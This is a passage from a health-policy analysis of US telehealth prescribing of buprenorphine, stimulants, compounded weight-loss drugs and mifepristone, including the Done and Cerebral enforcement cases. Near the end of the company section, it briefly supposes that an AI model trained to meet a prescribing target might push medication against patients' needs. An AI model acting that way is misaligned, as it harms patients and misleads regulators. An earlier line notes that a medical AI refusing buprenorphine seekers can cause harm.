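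On these figures, fewer than 3% of new courses depended on the suspension. The true share could be lower, because some patients had met the clinician more than two years before. It could also be higher, because the study covered only clinicians who had practised continuously since 2018, which excluded any who began later, perhaps at a new telehealth company. Either way, a study that compares telehealth with office visits mostly measures the effect of seeing a doctor on a screen, and provides less evidence about patients whom the doctor has never examined.

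### Buprenorphine: about as many people started treatment

Buprenorphine is an opioid, but it carries less risk of misuse and overdose than methadone and lowers the risk of dying from other opioids. One hope for the suspension was that more people would start taking it.

The number of patients starting buprenorphine did not clearly rise after the examination rule was suspended in 2020. *Trends in In-Person and Telehealth-Involved Controlled Medication Initiations Among Adults* (2024), from the US health department's planning office (ASPE), found that between four and five in every 100,000 privately insured adults started the drug each month from January 2019 to June 2023, with no clear change in 2020. Telehealth went from almost none of these starts to an average of 21%, while in-person starts fell by a similar amount. *Associations Between State Policies Facilitating Telehealth and Buprenorphine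 Episode Initiation and Duration* (Stein, Saloner and colleagues, 2024) used pharmacy records that cover most of the country and counted 551,752 new courses from mid-March to December 2020, compared with 580,931 in the same months of 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The suspension may still have prevented a collapse in buprenorphine treatment. Stein and colleagues note that treatment for alcohol addiction declined early in the pandemic, while buprenorphine treatment held roughly steady. But Currie, Schnell and colleagues (2021) found in *Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics and Buprenorphine for Opioid Use Disorder* that buprenorphine prescribing to new patients was 18% below its projected level in the spring of 2020, while prescribing to existing patients stayed on trend.

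People who had already started the drug did stay on it longer. Courses that began in the first two weeks of March 2020 lasted an average of 149.5 days, about ten days longer than courses that began in the same weeks of 2019. Stein and colleagues could not see which patients used telehealth, and the increase may instead have come from people stuck at home finding appointments easier to keep.

### Retention and overdose

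The largest studies of outcomes use Medicare data. *Receipt of Telehealth Services, Receipt and Retention of Medications* (Jones, Shoff and colleagues, 2022) compared 105,240 people who began care for opioid addiction between March and August 2019 with 70,538 who began in the same months of 2020. It followed each group until the next February.

| | 2019 group | 2020 group |
|---|---|---|
| Used telehealth for opioid addiction | 0.6% | 19.6% |
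| Received any addiction medicine | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Received buprenorphine from a pharmacy | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Had an overdose that needed medical treatment | 18.5% | 18.4% |

A larger share of the 2020 group received medicine, but the increase came from methadone clinics, which Medicare had just begun to cover. The share who received buprenorphine from pharmacies declined slightly, even though the suspension was supposed to make the drug easier to get.

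The results that favour telehealth come from comparing users with non-users within the 2020 group. Among patients on medicine, telehealth users had 27% higher odds of having it on at least 80% of days. Across the whole group, telehealth users had 33% lower odds of a treated overdose. Jones, Shoff and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Receipt of Opioid Use Disorder–Related Telehealth Services and Medications*, later linked nearly the same patients to death records and found that telehealth users also had 33% lower odds of a fatal overdose.

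Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether patients received medicine, so their overdose results describe the benefit of telehealth apart from any drug and are not evidence that remote prescribing saves lives. At least a third of the telehealth users received no addiction medicine.

*Telemedicine Buprenorphine Initiation and Retention in Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Hammerslag, Mack and colleagues, 2023) examined prescribing more directly. It covered people in Kentucky and Ohio on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, who started buprenorphine between April and September 2020. Those who started after a telehealth visit had 13% higher odds of staying on the drug for 90 days in Kentucky and 19% higher odds in Ohio than those who started without one. Nonfatal overdoses were about equally common in both groups, though there were too few to rule out a moderate difference.

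### What this means for 1,000 patients

In the 2020 Medicare group, 358 of 70,479 patients died of an overdose, or 5.1 per 1,000. About a fifth of the group had used telehealth. If their odds of dying were a third lower than those of similar patients who had not, the overall rate of 5.1 implies about 3.6 deaths per 1,000 with telehealth and 5.4 without it, a difference of just under two per 1,000 over roughly nine months. Given the study's margin of error, the difference could be as small as 0.4 or as large as three.

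The same calculation gives approximate figures for the other outcomes:

| Outcome, per 1,000 patients | Without telehealth | With telehealth |
|---|---|---|
| Died of an overdose (Medicare) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Had a treated overdose (Medicare) | 195 | 140 |
| Still on buprenorphine after 90 days (Kentucky) | 445 | 475 |
| Still on buprenorphine after 90 days (Ohio) | 280 | 316 |

The difference in the second row looks too large to be due to telehealth alone. If telehealth had prevented 55 treated overdoses per 1,000 among a fifth of the patients, the rate for the whole group should have fallen by about 11 per 1,000 compared with 2019, but it fell by only one. A more dangerous drug supply may have offset the benefit, or the people who used telehealth may already have been less likely to overdose.

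### Patients who choose telehealth are different

Hammerslag and colleagues found that people who had recently overdosed had 26% to 33% lower odds of starting buprenorphine by telehealth, and more than four times the odds of a later overdose. A simple comparison would therefore overstate the benefit of telehealth, because the people who used it were at lower risk to begin with.

Researchers can adjust for an earlier overdose because it appears in insurance records, but the records do not show how severe an addiction is, or whether someone has a private room, a working phone and the motivation to keep an appointment. The Medicare studies also counted telehealth visits at any point during the study. A patient who died in the first week had little chance to have one, so early deaths tend to count against the group without telehealth.

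*Telemedicine Use and Quality of Opioid Use Disorder Treatment in the US* (Hailu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians instead of patients to try to avoid the problem. It divided 1,768 clinicians into three groups by how much telehealth they used in the first year of the pandemic. The top third held about 70% of their visits remotely and the bottom third about 2%. If telehealth improved care, results for the top third's patients should have improved more since the year before the pandemic.

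Across 11,801 privately insured patients, the study found no significant difference in the number of visits, the share who started medicine, the share who kept taking it, or overdoses and other complications. This design is more convincing than a comparison of patients who chose telehealth with patients who didn't. Its result is less favorable to telehealth, though it also found no harm. But the study had far fewer patients than the Medicare studies, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

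### Deaths involving buprenorphine

Regulators worried that patients would sell or misuse buprenorphine if doctors prescribed it remotely. *Trends and Characteristics of Buprenorphine-Involved Overdose Deaths* (Tanz, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined 74,474 opioid overdose deaths in 31 states and the District of Columbia between July 2019 and June 2021 for signs of this. Buprenorphine contributed to 1,955 of them, or 2.6%.

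The typical monthly number of deaths involving buprenorphine rose 27%, from 67 before the suspension to 85 after it. Opioid deaths as a whole rose 36%, and buprenorphine's share of them did not grow. Nearly all the additional buprenorphine deaths also involved illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. In a slightly larger set of states, 93% of the people whose deaths involved buprenorphine had taken at least one other drug.

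Investigators found evidence that only about a fifth of these people were receiving medicine for opioid addiction. Some of the others had probably obtained buprenorphine from someone else's prescription. So diversion happens, but there is no sign that remote prescribing made it a larger part of the overdose problem.

### Treatment by telehealth alone

Recent studies include more patients who never visit a clinic. *Retention in Telehealth-Delivered Buprenorphine Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder* (2026) covers more than 20,000 patients of the telehealth provider Boulder Care, most of them on Medicaid, and follows some for two years. The researchers, who work for the company, report that patients stayed in treatment at substantially higher rates than in earlier studies. The comparison is rough because those studies involved different patients in different years, but the results do show that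 treatment without office visits can work for many people.

*Telemedicine and increased retention in medications for opioid use disorder treatment* (2026) also links telehealth to better retention, using records from an academic medical centre in South Carolina. Neither study establishes whether an in-person examination would have helped. McGinty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had compared remote buprenorphine patients who had met their prescriber in person with those who had not.

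### Stimulants: who received more

Stimulants such as Adderall raise the opposite concern, that too many people will get them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracked stimulant prescriptions among people aged 5 to 64 with insurance through an employer. The table shows the share who filled at least one during the year (Danielson, Bohm and colleagues, 2023, *Trends in Stimulant Prescription Fills Among Commercially Insured Children and Adults*).

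| Group | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 5 to 64 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Girls and women aged 15 to 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Women aged 20 to 24 | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Women aged 35 to 39 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Men aged 35 to 39 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Boys aged 10 to 14 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 9.9% |

Prescribing to adults in their late thirties had been growing by more than 6% a year before the pandemic, then grew by about 15% to 18% in a single year. Prescribing to women in their early twenties had been falling, then suddenly rose by 19%. Boys, who have the highest rates, received slightly fewer prescriptions.

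No one knows how much of the rise telehealth caused. The CDC's data do not record whether a prescription followed a remote visit, and they leave out drugs that people paid for themselves. In ASPE's data, which do distinguish remote visits, a telehealth visit preceded or accompanied about a third of new stimulant prescriptions between March 2020 and June 2023. That is an upper limit for these patients, because some also saw a doctor in person around the same time. But the data can miss visits that insurance did not cover, which are common in mental health care.

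In ASPE's figures, telehealth at first replaced office visits almost one for one. After March 2020 the total number of new stimulant patients grew steadily, and nearly all of the growth came from people who had only in-person visits. Telehealth may still have contributed to this growth, because the number of patients starting stimulants through telehealth stayed at its March 2020 level as offices reopened, while the numbers for sedatives and opioid painkillers declined. The returning office patients therefore added to the stimulant total.

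Another finding suggests that telehealth was not the main cause. Epic Research's *ADHD Medications Prescribed at Similar Rates During Telehealth and In Person Visits* found that about 60% of patients with a first ADHD diagnosis received medicine within 30 days, whether the visit was remote or in an office. But according to Axios' *Telehealth didn't drive up ADHD prescriptions at large health centers* (2023), the data came from more than 200 large health systems, which may prescribe more cautiously than companies that treat only ADHD.

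New stimulant prescriptions surged similarly in Ontario, Canada, where the US examination rule never applied. *Population-Level Trends in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medication Prescribing* (2025) reports that they grew by 7.4% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 29.2% a year from 2020 to 2023, with the largest increases among women aged 25 to 44. The suspension of the US rule could not have caused Ontario's surge, though telehealth may have contributed to it.

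### Later addiction among stimulant patients

Three studies from 2025 compared addiction or drug misuse between telehealth and in-person patients. The largest study of new stimulant patients followed 77,153 people aged 12 to 64 who began taking the drugs in 2021. Within a year, 3.7% of those who had started by telehealth were diagnosed with addiction to some substance, compared with 3.2% of the rest. According to the University of Michigan's *Does getting ADHD drugs via telehealth increase addiction risk?*, the telehealth patients were more likely to have depression, anxiety or another psychiatric condition, and once the researchers accounted for this, the difference disappeared except among people aged 26 to 34.

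Selection therefore seems to have biased the buprenorphine and stimulant comparisons in opposite directions. In Kentucky and Ohio, buprenorphine patients with a recent overdose were less likely to start remotely, which made telehealth look safer than it was. Stimulant patients with other psychiatric conditions were more likely to start remotely, which made telehealth look more dangerous than it was.

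In a survey of 63,795 adults, telehealth use in the past year was also not significantly linked to misuse of prescription opioids, sedatives or stimulants after the researchers accounted for whether people had misused the same drug before. Before that adjustment, people who had used telehealth had 25% to 46% higher odds of misuse, according to Psychiatric News' *Stimulant Prescription Via Telehealth Does Not Increase Substance Misuse Risk, Studies Find* (2025).

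The most worrying result comes from a Boston health system, where Vinod Rao and colleagues studied 7,944 ADHD patients who received their first stimulant prescription between March 2020 and August 2023. *Telehealth Prescribing of ADHD Medications* (Nonacs, 2025) reports that 17 of the 3,981 patients who received that prescription in a telehealth visit later became addicted to stimulants, a category that includes cocaine and methamphetamine. Two of the 3,963 in-person patients did, a difference of about four people per 1,000. After adjustment, the odds were about six times higher with telehealth, but the margin of error ran from 1.3 to 28 times. The researchers thought the difference in stimulant addiction could be a coincidence, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find That, Overall, Prescribing ADHD Medications Via Telehealth*. They found no significant increase in addiction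 overall.

Rao's team also made the comparison that matters most for the examination rule, between the 720 patients who had never met their prescriber in person when they received their first prescription and the other 7,224. After adjustment, the 720 were no more likely to develop an addiction. However, only three of them became addicted to stimulants, too few to establish that the examination makes no difference.

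### A prescription is not yet a medicine

Stimulants were in short supply for much of this period. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* (Staley and colleagues, 2024) reports on a national survey from late 2023, in which 71.5% of adults who took stimulants said they had had trouble filling a prescription in the past year because the drug was unavailable. About half of adults with ADHD had used telehealth for the condition at some point.

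*Examining Regulatory Classifications and Social Determinants of Health* (2026) looked more closely at 141 people in the same survey who had used telehealth for ADHD and were taking medicine. Among those on controlled drugs, 75.8% had trouble getting them, compared with 45.7% of those on other ADHD drugs. Telehealth had spared them a trip to the doctor, but it could not ensure that pharmacies had the drug in stock.

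The additional prescriptions presumably made the shortage worse, whether or not they were due to telehealth. Nobody knows how many were, so telehealth's contribution to the shortage is unknown. Any effect would have fallen partly on existing patients, who had to compete with new ones for the same tablets.

### Who gained access

In 2020, Medicare patients in rural counties were about as likely as those in cities to use telehealth for opioid addiction, after adjustment for other differences. Their odds of using it for mental health and addiction care as a whole were 21% lower, although one would expect telehealth to help rural patients most. On both measures, patients in the South had lower odds of using telehealth than those in the Northeast.

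Hailu and colleagues found that clinicians who used telehealth heavily had about 21% of their patients in the poorest quarter of counties, compared with 37% for clinicians who used little telehealth. The heavy users' patients were also more likely to live in a metropolitan area.

Black patients gained less than white patients. Their odds of starting buprenorphine by telehealth were 40% lower in Kentucky and 22% lower in Ohio. In both states they were much less likely to stay on the drug for 90 days, regardless of how they had started it.

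The patients who most clearly benefited were those who started medication remotely without having recently seen their prescriber in person. McGinty and colleagues counted 6,313 such starts. Some of these patients could presumably have found a clinician nearby, and others might have gone untreated. Patients who started with a psychiatrist or other behavioural health doctor were more likely to have had no in-person visit than those who started with a primary care doctor, which would make sense if specialists were harder to reach.

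There is little evidence about people with no psychiatrist nearby, although the DEA used their situation to justify much of its 2026 rule. ASPE suggests that a shortage of local specialists may explain why stimulant patients kept using telehealth after offices reopened, but it did not test this. *Exploring the Association Between Social Determinants of Health and Telehealth Utilization* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied which adults with ADHD use telehealth. One benefit for people with no psychiatrist nearby may have been more follow-up care. A study of privately insured patients linked telehealth to better odds of a follow-up visit, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than Half of New Stimulant Prescriptions at Pandemic's Height* (2024).

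If a medical AI assistant turns away someone seeking buprenorphine, that person may turn to illegal fentanyl, whereas a delay in starting a stimulant is usually less dangerous. Regulators therefore have reason to set different conditions for different drugs and patients instead of one rule for every remote service. They should also require records of which patients had no other source of care, because the effect of suspending the examination rule is still uncertain without them.

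## Telehealth companies built around a few drugs

After the DEA suspended the in-person examination requirement in 2020, companies could recruit patients nationwide for drugs that had usually required an office visit. Done and Cerebral did this with stimulants for ADHD. Hims & Hers later built a large business on weight-loss drugs, which are not controlled substances. Licensed clinicians signed the prescriptions at all three companies, but company policy influenced what they signed. State medical boards could discipline the clinicians but did not license the companies, so prosecutors, the FTC and the FDA each had to find a law that covered the companies' conduct.

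### Done's subscriptions

Done Global, based in California, charged a monthly fee for online diagnosis and treatment of ADHD. More than 100,000 patients got Adderall prescriptions through it (Winkler, 2025, *ADHD Startup's Founder Is Found Guilty of Conspiracy in Adderall Case*). Adderall is a Schedule II drug, so patients who stay on it need repeated new prescriptions, and Done's income depended on patients who kept paying for them.

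The company spent more than $40 million on social media advertisements. According to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), some of these led people to believe they had ADHD when they had another mental health condition or were merely inattentive while working from home. Evidence at the trial of two executives showed what happened after people signed up:

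1. A clinician saw the patient for a first appointment, which Done capped at half the length of a typical examination.
2. Done pressed the clinician to diagnose ADHD and prescribe a stimulant, even when the clinician doubted the diagnosis or saw a risk of serious side effects.
3. From then on, Done's software generated messages that the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician signed a new prescription on the strength of the message.

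Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not prescribe this way, and it did not let clinicians discharge patients. David Brody, the clinical president, prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people, about 60 each, without evaluating any of them or opening their records.

Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were on involuntary psychiatric holds and after some had died. Three mothers testified that Done ignored their warnings against prescribing to their children.

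Because of the DEA's waiver, prosecutors could not rely on the lack of an in-person examination. They had to show that the prescriptions had no legitimate medical purpose, and Done's business practices helped them do so. The law firm AGG concluded in *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking* that prosecutors may now use subscription models, automated refills, clinicians' pay and limits on visits as evidence that executives knew what they were doing.

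By 2023, before the courts acted, some pharmacies were refusing prescriptions from clinicians linked to Done, according to the Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*. Ruthia He, the founder and chief executive, set up a second business, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around these refusals. She and Brody also deceived insurers, for example by claiming that patients had already tried other drugs without success, and insurers paid about $12.3 million as a result.

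Authorities arrested the two executives in June 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done convicted in Adderall fraud scheme* reported that theirs was the first federal prosecution of a telehealth company's executives for illegal drug distribution. On 18 November 2025, a San Francisco jury convicted both of distributing controlled substances and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. After a grand jury demanded documents, she had deleted some, told employees to delete others, and moved sensitive discussions to encrypted apps. On 7 July 2026, a judge sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

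In December 2025 a grand jury also indicted Done Global itself and Mindful Mental Wellness. That indictment alleged more than 40 million pills and over $100 million in revenue. When the executives were sentenced, the government put the totals at 37 million pills and $90 million.

### Cerebral's prescribing targets

Cerebral sold monthly subscriptions for therapy, medication or both to hundreds of thousands of people. Most of its clinicians were contractors who earned $35 to $45 a visit. The company admitted in a non-prosecution agreement (Department of Justice, 2024) that it had tried to increase prescribing to keep customers.

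The company's main target was the share of patients on medication plans who received a prescription after their first 30-minute visit. That share fell from about 95% in January 2021 to 91% in March. The chief executive believed that patients with prescriptions stayed subscribed for longer, and ordered staff to bring it back to 95%, calling this the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY".

A Cerebral clinician who saw 20 new patients in a month had to prescribe to at least 19 of them to meet the target. If five left without a prescription, her rate was 25%, above the 20% at which Cerebral told supervisors to ask for a clinical reason and, where appropriate, issue a disciplinary flag.

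The target applied whether or not a patient's condition called for medication. Managers knew that it had no basis in medical research and that there were good reasons not to prescribe to some patients, such as those who were undecided or seeking drugs to misuse. They did not consult the company's board of clinical advisers. From January 2022, supervisors could earn bonuses for raising the figure, but only two did, and each received $1,500.

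The campaign did not meet its goal. The share fell to about 83% by December 2021 and did not recover. Some clinicians complained of pressure to push pills, and managers scaled back some of the disciplinary measures.

Cerebral had more success with stimulants. In October 2021 it calculated that retention was about 5% to 8% higher among ADHD patients who received a controlled drug than among those who received another ADHD medicine. In the next month's data, 52.7% of its 2,128 patients with ADHD and no other condition had been prescribed a stimulant. Managers set out to raise that share to nearly 100%.

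They emailed more than 500 clinicians over three months and flagged more than 1,700 patient charts for review. The emails suggested changing the drug or changing the diagnostic codes to "more accurately reflect and justify" the treatment. Managers who reviewed one month's results concluded that 240 of 800 flagged patients had received medication they would not otherwise have been prescribed.

That estimate is unusually direct evidence that a company changed its clinicians' decisions. It does not show that all 240 prescriptions were wrong, since stimulants are generally the first treatment for adults whose only diagnosis is ADHD. But the company sent the emails just after working out how much longer stimulant patients stayed.

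Cerebral's pay also favored prescribing controlled drugs. Clinicians received an extra $10 for checking a prescription monitoring database when they prescribed a stimulant for ADHD, but nothing for checking it for other patients. Staff who covered for absent clinicians earned $25 for each controlled prescription and $10 for any other. The company had thousands of duplicate accounts. According to the Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*, at least one patient obtained stimulants from several Cerebral clinicians after it had flagged that person for misuse.

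Cerebral dismissed its chief executive, Kyle Robertson, in May 2022 and stopped prescribing controlled substances that October. It later settled with three authorities:

| Authority | To pay | Deferred or suspended |
|---|---|---|
| New York attorney general, January 2024 | $740,000 | None |
| FTC, proposed order of April 2024 | About $5.1 million in refunds and a $2 million penalty | $8 million |
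| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $3.65 million | $2.92 million |

Cerebral could not afford the full penalties, so it had to pay about $11.5 million and may never have to pay another $10.9 million. Prosecutors will waive the fine they deferred when the 30-month agreement ends if Cerebral has complied and still cannot afford to pay.

Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the New York case concerned charges that continued after customers had cancelled. The FTC complained about cancellations too, alleging that Cerebral had introduced an easy cancellation button in April 2020 and removed it two weeks later because more people were leaving. It also alleged that the company had given data on nearly 3.2 million people to firms such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The order would ban Cerebral from using health information for most advertising, but it did not address the prescribing targets.

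Robertson did not join the FTC settlement and went on to lead another telehealth company, Zealthy. The Justice Department has since asked a court to freeze Zealthy's assets, alleging that Robertson charged tens of thousands of people without their consent while running the two companies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *DOJ seeks immediate asset freeze, receivership against telehealth company Zealthy*.

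### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Compounding means mixing or altering a drug's ingredients to suit a particular patient, for example by leaving out a dye the patient is allergic to. The FDA does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before pharmacies sell them. Pharmacies are normally not allowed to mass-produce copies of a commercially available drug, but a shortage relaxes that limit.

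Such a shortage affected semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Wegovy and Ozempic, and tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Zepbound. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Hims & Hers began offering compounded semaglutide injections from partner pharmacies in early 2024, at lower prices than the branded drugs. Duprey (2026) reported in *FDA and HHS Hammer Hims & Hers In Compounded Drug Crackdown* that the company projected $725 million in weight-loss revenue for 2025, about 30% of its total.

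By early 2025 the FDA had declared both shortages over. The regulatory affairs society RAPS reported that several sellers carried on, arguing that their products were custom-made. Federal law gives this argument some support, because a changed formula does not count as a copy if the prescriber determines that the change makes a significant difference for that patient.

The FDA began with the advertising, publishing warning letters to dozens of telehealth companies and clinics in September 2025. According to PBS (2025), this was its first action against telehealth companies for promoting unofficial versions of prescription drugs. Hims received one letter for each of its two websites. The FDA objected to claims such as "the same active ingredient" as Wegovy, saying they implied that the products were the same as approved ones.

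Hims replied that its website already told customers that compounded treatments lacked FDA approval, Cheddar reported. A disclaimer had helped ConfiMed defeat a consumer protection claim in Kansas, but it gives Hims less protection because federal law treats a drug as misbranded if its labelling is misleading "in any particular", and applies a similar test to advertisements for compounded drugs. The letters did not stop sales, however, and a Citi analyst pointed out that Hims could still sell compounded semaglutide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hims Falls as FDA Posts Warning Letter on Semaglutide Claims* (2025).

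On 5 February 2026, Hims launched a compounded semaglutide pill at $49 a month as an alternative to Novo Nordisk's new Wegovy pill. A day later, the FDA announced plans to restrict the supply of ingredients for such copies, and the health department referred Hims to the Justice Department. Hims then withdrew the pill.

On 9 March Hims settled a patent suit by its competitor Novo Nordisk. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, Hims agreed to sell the branded drugs and to stop advertising compounded versions except where medically necessary. Hims had not made this commitment in response to the FDA's letters.

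Meanwhile, the FDA turned to smaller sellers. It published 30 more warning letters in March (Fierce Healthcare, *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*) and another 25 in June (McDermott Will & Schulte, *FDA takes aim at misleading claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs*, 2026). In September it warned a major compounding pharmacy about copying GLP-1 drugs in "inordinate amounts" (CBS News, *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*).

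The market has survived all this. *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that nearly one in five patients on these drugs still took the cheaper alternatives in July 2026.

Federal policy has also loosened for some other compounded drugs. In late October the health department said it would not act against licensed pharmacies that compound certain unapproved peptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) cites public interest in these peptides and the lack of approved products. Within three weeks Hims launched five compounded peptide and longevity treatments under the policy, according to *Hims & Hers pushes beyond weight loss with Peptides+* (2026).

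### What each authority could reach

The FDA has authority over drugs and what sellers say about them. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) objected that the company OrderlyMeds had shown pictures of drugs with its own logo on the labels, although it did not make the drugs. The agency can also act on drug quality. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) told Boothwyn Pharmacy that the pharmacy had distributed a tirzepatide mixture that failed sterility testing, as well as drugs whose strength did not match the label.

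The FDA can test a telehealth company's drugs and read its advertisements, but reviewing a doctor's decision to prescribe is the work of a state medical board. Suppose doctors working for a website prescribe semaglutide with added vitamin B12 to 10,000 people and record each time that the patient needs the vitamin. To show that a particular patient did not need it, the board would have to study that patient's records and overrule the doctor.

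The FDA can partly get around this by looking at volume. It is hard to believe that 10,000 people all need the same unusual formula, and a charge of copying in "inordinate amounts" depends more on sales volume than on any one patient's needs.

None of these authorities licensed the companies as prescribers. The DEA's plan to register online platforms would have come closest, but the agency dropped it from its 2026 rule.

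| Authority | Could act against | Could not easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| State medical board | A clinician's licence | The company's targets and pay |
| FDA | The drug, its label and its advertising | Whether a patient needed it |
| FTC | False promises, billing, misuse of data | The quality of prescribing |
| Federal prosecutors | Companies and executives who broke drug laws | Poor care that was not a crime |

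Prosecutors had the strongest powers, but these depended on the drug. Done's executives faced long sentences because the stimulants they sold are controlled substances. If they had sold antidepressants or weight-loss drugs in the same way, prosecutors could not have charged them with distributing controlled substances and would probably have had to rely on fraud or misbranding charges.

### The companies' defence

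When pharmacy chains began blocking Done's prescriptions, its executives claimed to have robust compliance measures, a claim the IRS release describes as false. A company like Done could also argue that it gives people access to care and that its clinicians decide for themselves what to prescribe. The trial evidence contradicts the second argument, since clinicians who declined to take part lost their jobs and those who stayed could not discharge patients. Cerebral's record is more mixed. Its clinicians had some independence, since they prescribed less often after first visits even as managers pressed them to prescribe more, but the emails about stimulants changed what patients received.

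The argument about access is stronger, because many people with ADHD struggle to find a psychiatrist and losing a supplier can hurt them. When the authorities arrested Done's executives in June 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that patients who lost access to stimulants could face a higher risk of injury and overdose. The government's totals for Done do not separate patients who had ADHD from those who did not, so we cannot tell from them how much useful care the company provided. Still, unmet need does not explain why Done ignored families who reported psychosis. Longer first appointments would have reduced the number of patients each clinician could see, but checking a record before renewing a prescription would have taken only minutes.

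*'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that sellers of compounded drugs argue that they lower prices, widen access and help patients who need an individual formula. The price argument is credible, because so many patients still choose these versions. The argument about individual needs fits poorly with a mass-marketed pill. Critics worry about safety, and the Boothwyn letter gives an example of the problems that concern them, but it covers only one pharmacy and does not show how common such problems are.

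Hims has since made approved drugs available on the same website. According to *Lilly–Hims & Hers GLP-1 Deal Tests Whether Convenience Can Deliver Continuity* (Gerlach, 2026), an agreement of 6 November 2026 lets Hims patients buy Zepbound and another Lilly drug at Lilly's standard self-pay prices. This keeps the convenience of telehealth and addresses the concern about quality, but it doesn't help people who could afford only the compounded version.

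### From warning to penalty

The Wall Street Journal began reporting in 2022 that Done's clinicians felt pressure to prescribe. For Cerebral, a reasonable starting date is the dismissal of its chief executive, although its clinicians had raised concerns inside the company by August 2021. For Hims, the starting date is when the FDA sent its letters, about a year and a half after the company began selling compounded semaglutide.

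| Company | Public warning | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Newspaper reports, 2022 | Prison sentences, July 2026 | About four years |
| Cerebral | Chief executive dismissed, May 2022 | FTC's proposed order, April 2024; agreement with prosecutors, November 2024 | Two to two and a half years |
| Hims | FDA letters, September 2025 | Most advertising of compounded versions ended under a private settlement, March 2026 | Six months, without a fine |

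Publicity and commercial pressure worked faster than the courts. Cerebral stopped prescribing controlled substances two years before it signed an agreement with prosecutors, and pharmacies were blocking Done's prescriptions well before the arrests. Of the three companies, Done had the most dangerous practices and took the longest to punish, partly because a criminal conviction requires proof of what executives knew.

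The most useful evidence against Done and Cerebral came from company instructions, pay and performance targets. The equivalents in an AI service are the model's training goals, the instructions the company gives it before each conversation, and any link between its recommendations and sales. Regulators should be able to inspect all of these without waiting for a criminal case. Some of Cerebral's clinicians resisted its 95% target, but a model trained to meet such a target might not.

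## Abortion pills by telehealth and conflicting state laws

US states disagree about whether doctors should be able to prescribe mifepristone for an abortion at all, though every state lets them prescribe stimulants and weight-loss drugs to suitable patients. Mifepristone is the first of the two drugs in the country's most common method of abortion. Thirteen states have banned abortion at all stages of pregnancy, which the US Supreme Court has allowed since 2022. Eight other states have laws to protect clinicians who prescribe abortion pills to patients in those thirteen, according to the Associated Press's *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026).

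Texas won a judgment against a New York doctor who prescribed abortion pills by telehealth, and Louisiana indicted her, but New York refused to enforce the judgment or extradite her. States with bans are now asking federal courts to strike down the laws that protect such doctors and to restore a rule that made patients collect mifepristone in person.

### The FDA's in-person rule

When the FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, it required clinicians to hand the drug to patients in a medical office, clinic or hospital, and did not allow pharmacies to dispense it (Upadhyay, Koenig and Meckstroth, 2021, *Safety and Efficacy of Telehealth Medication Abortions in the US*). The rule governed where patients received the drug, not how clinicians examined them. But because it made a visit unavoidable, it affected patients much as an in-person examination requirement would have.

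A federal judge suspended the rule for part of the pandemic. The FDA said in 2021 that it would stop enforcing the rule, and removed it in 2023. Prescribers and pharmacies still need certification, but a clinician can now treat the patient remotely and a pharmacy can mail the pills.

According to KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026), the FDA based its 2023 decision on a review of published research, more than five years of reports of harmful effects, safety information from the pandemic, and submissions from manufacturers, advocacy groups and individuals. The agency found "no new safety concerns".

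FDA approval does not require states to allow a drug. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that the agency's rules on mifepristone do not override West Virginia's abortion ban.

### What happened to 6,034 telehealth patients

*Effectiveness and safety of telehealth medication abortion in the USA* (Upadhyay, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,034 abortions that three online clinics provided between April 2021 and January 2022. The clinics worked in 20 states and Washington, DC, and relied mainly on the medical history patients gave. They sent a patient for an ultrasound if her pregnancy might be too advanced, or if she had signs of an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can be fatal. About 92% of patients had no ultrasound.

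| Outcome | Patients whose outcome was known (4,454) | Estimate for all 6,034 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete abortion without further treatment | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay or blood transfusion | 0.34% | 0.25% |
| Treatment for an ectopic pregnancy | 0.13% | 0.16% |
| Visit to an emergency department | 1.8% | 1.3% |

In 72% of cases, the patient and clinician communicated only by text message. These patients did about as well as those who had a video appointment. The results are also similar to those on the drug's label, which reports that 97.4% of 16,794 patients treated in person in US trials had complete abortions and fewer than 0.5% had serious adverse events.

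The study's main weakness is that outcomes are unknown for 1,580 patients (26%). Someone who ended up in hospital might not have answered the clinic's messages. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by assuming that these patients fared like similar patients who replied, and this lowered the estimated rate of serious adverse events.

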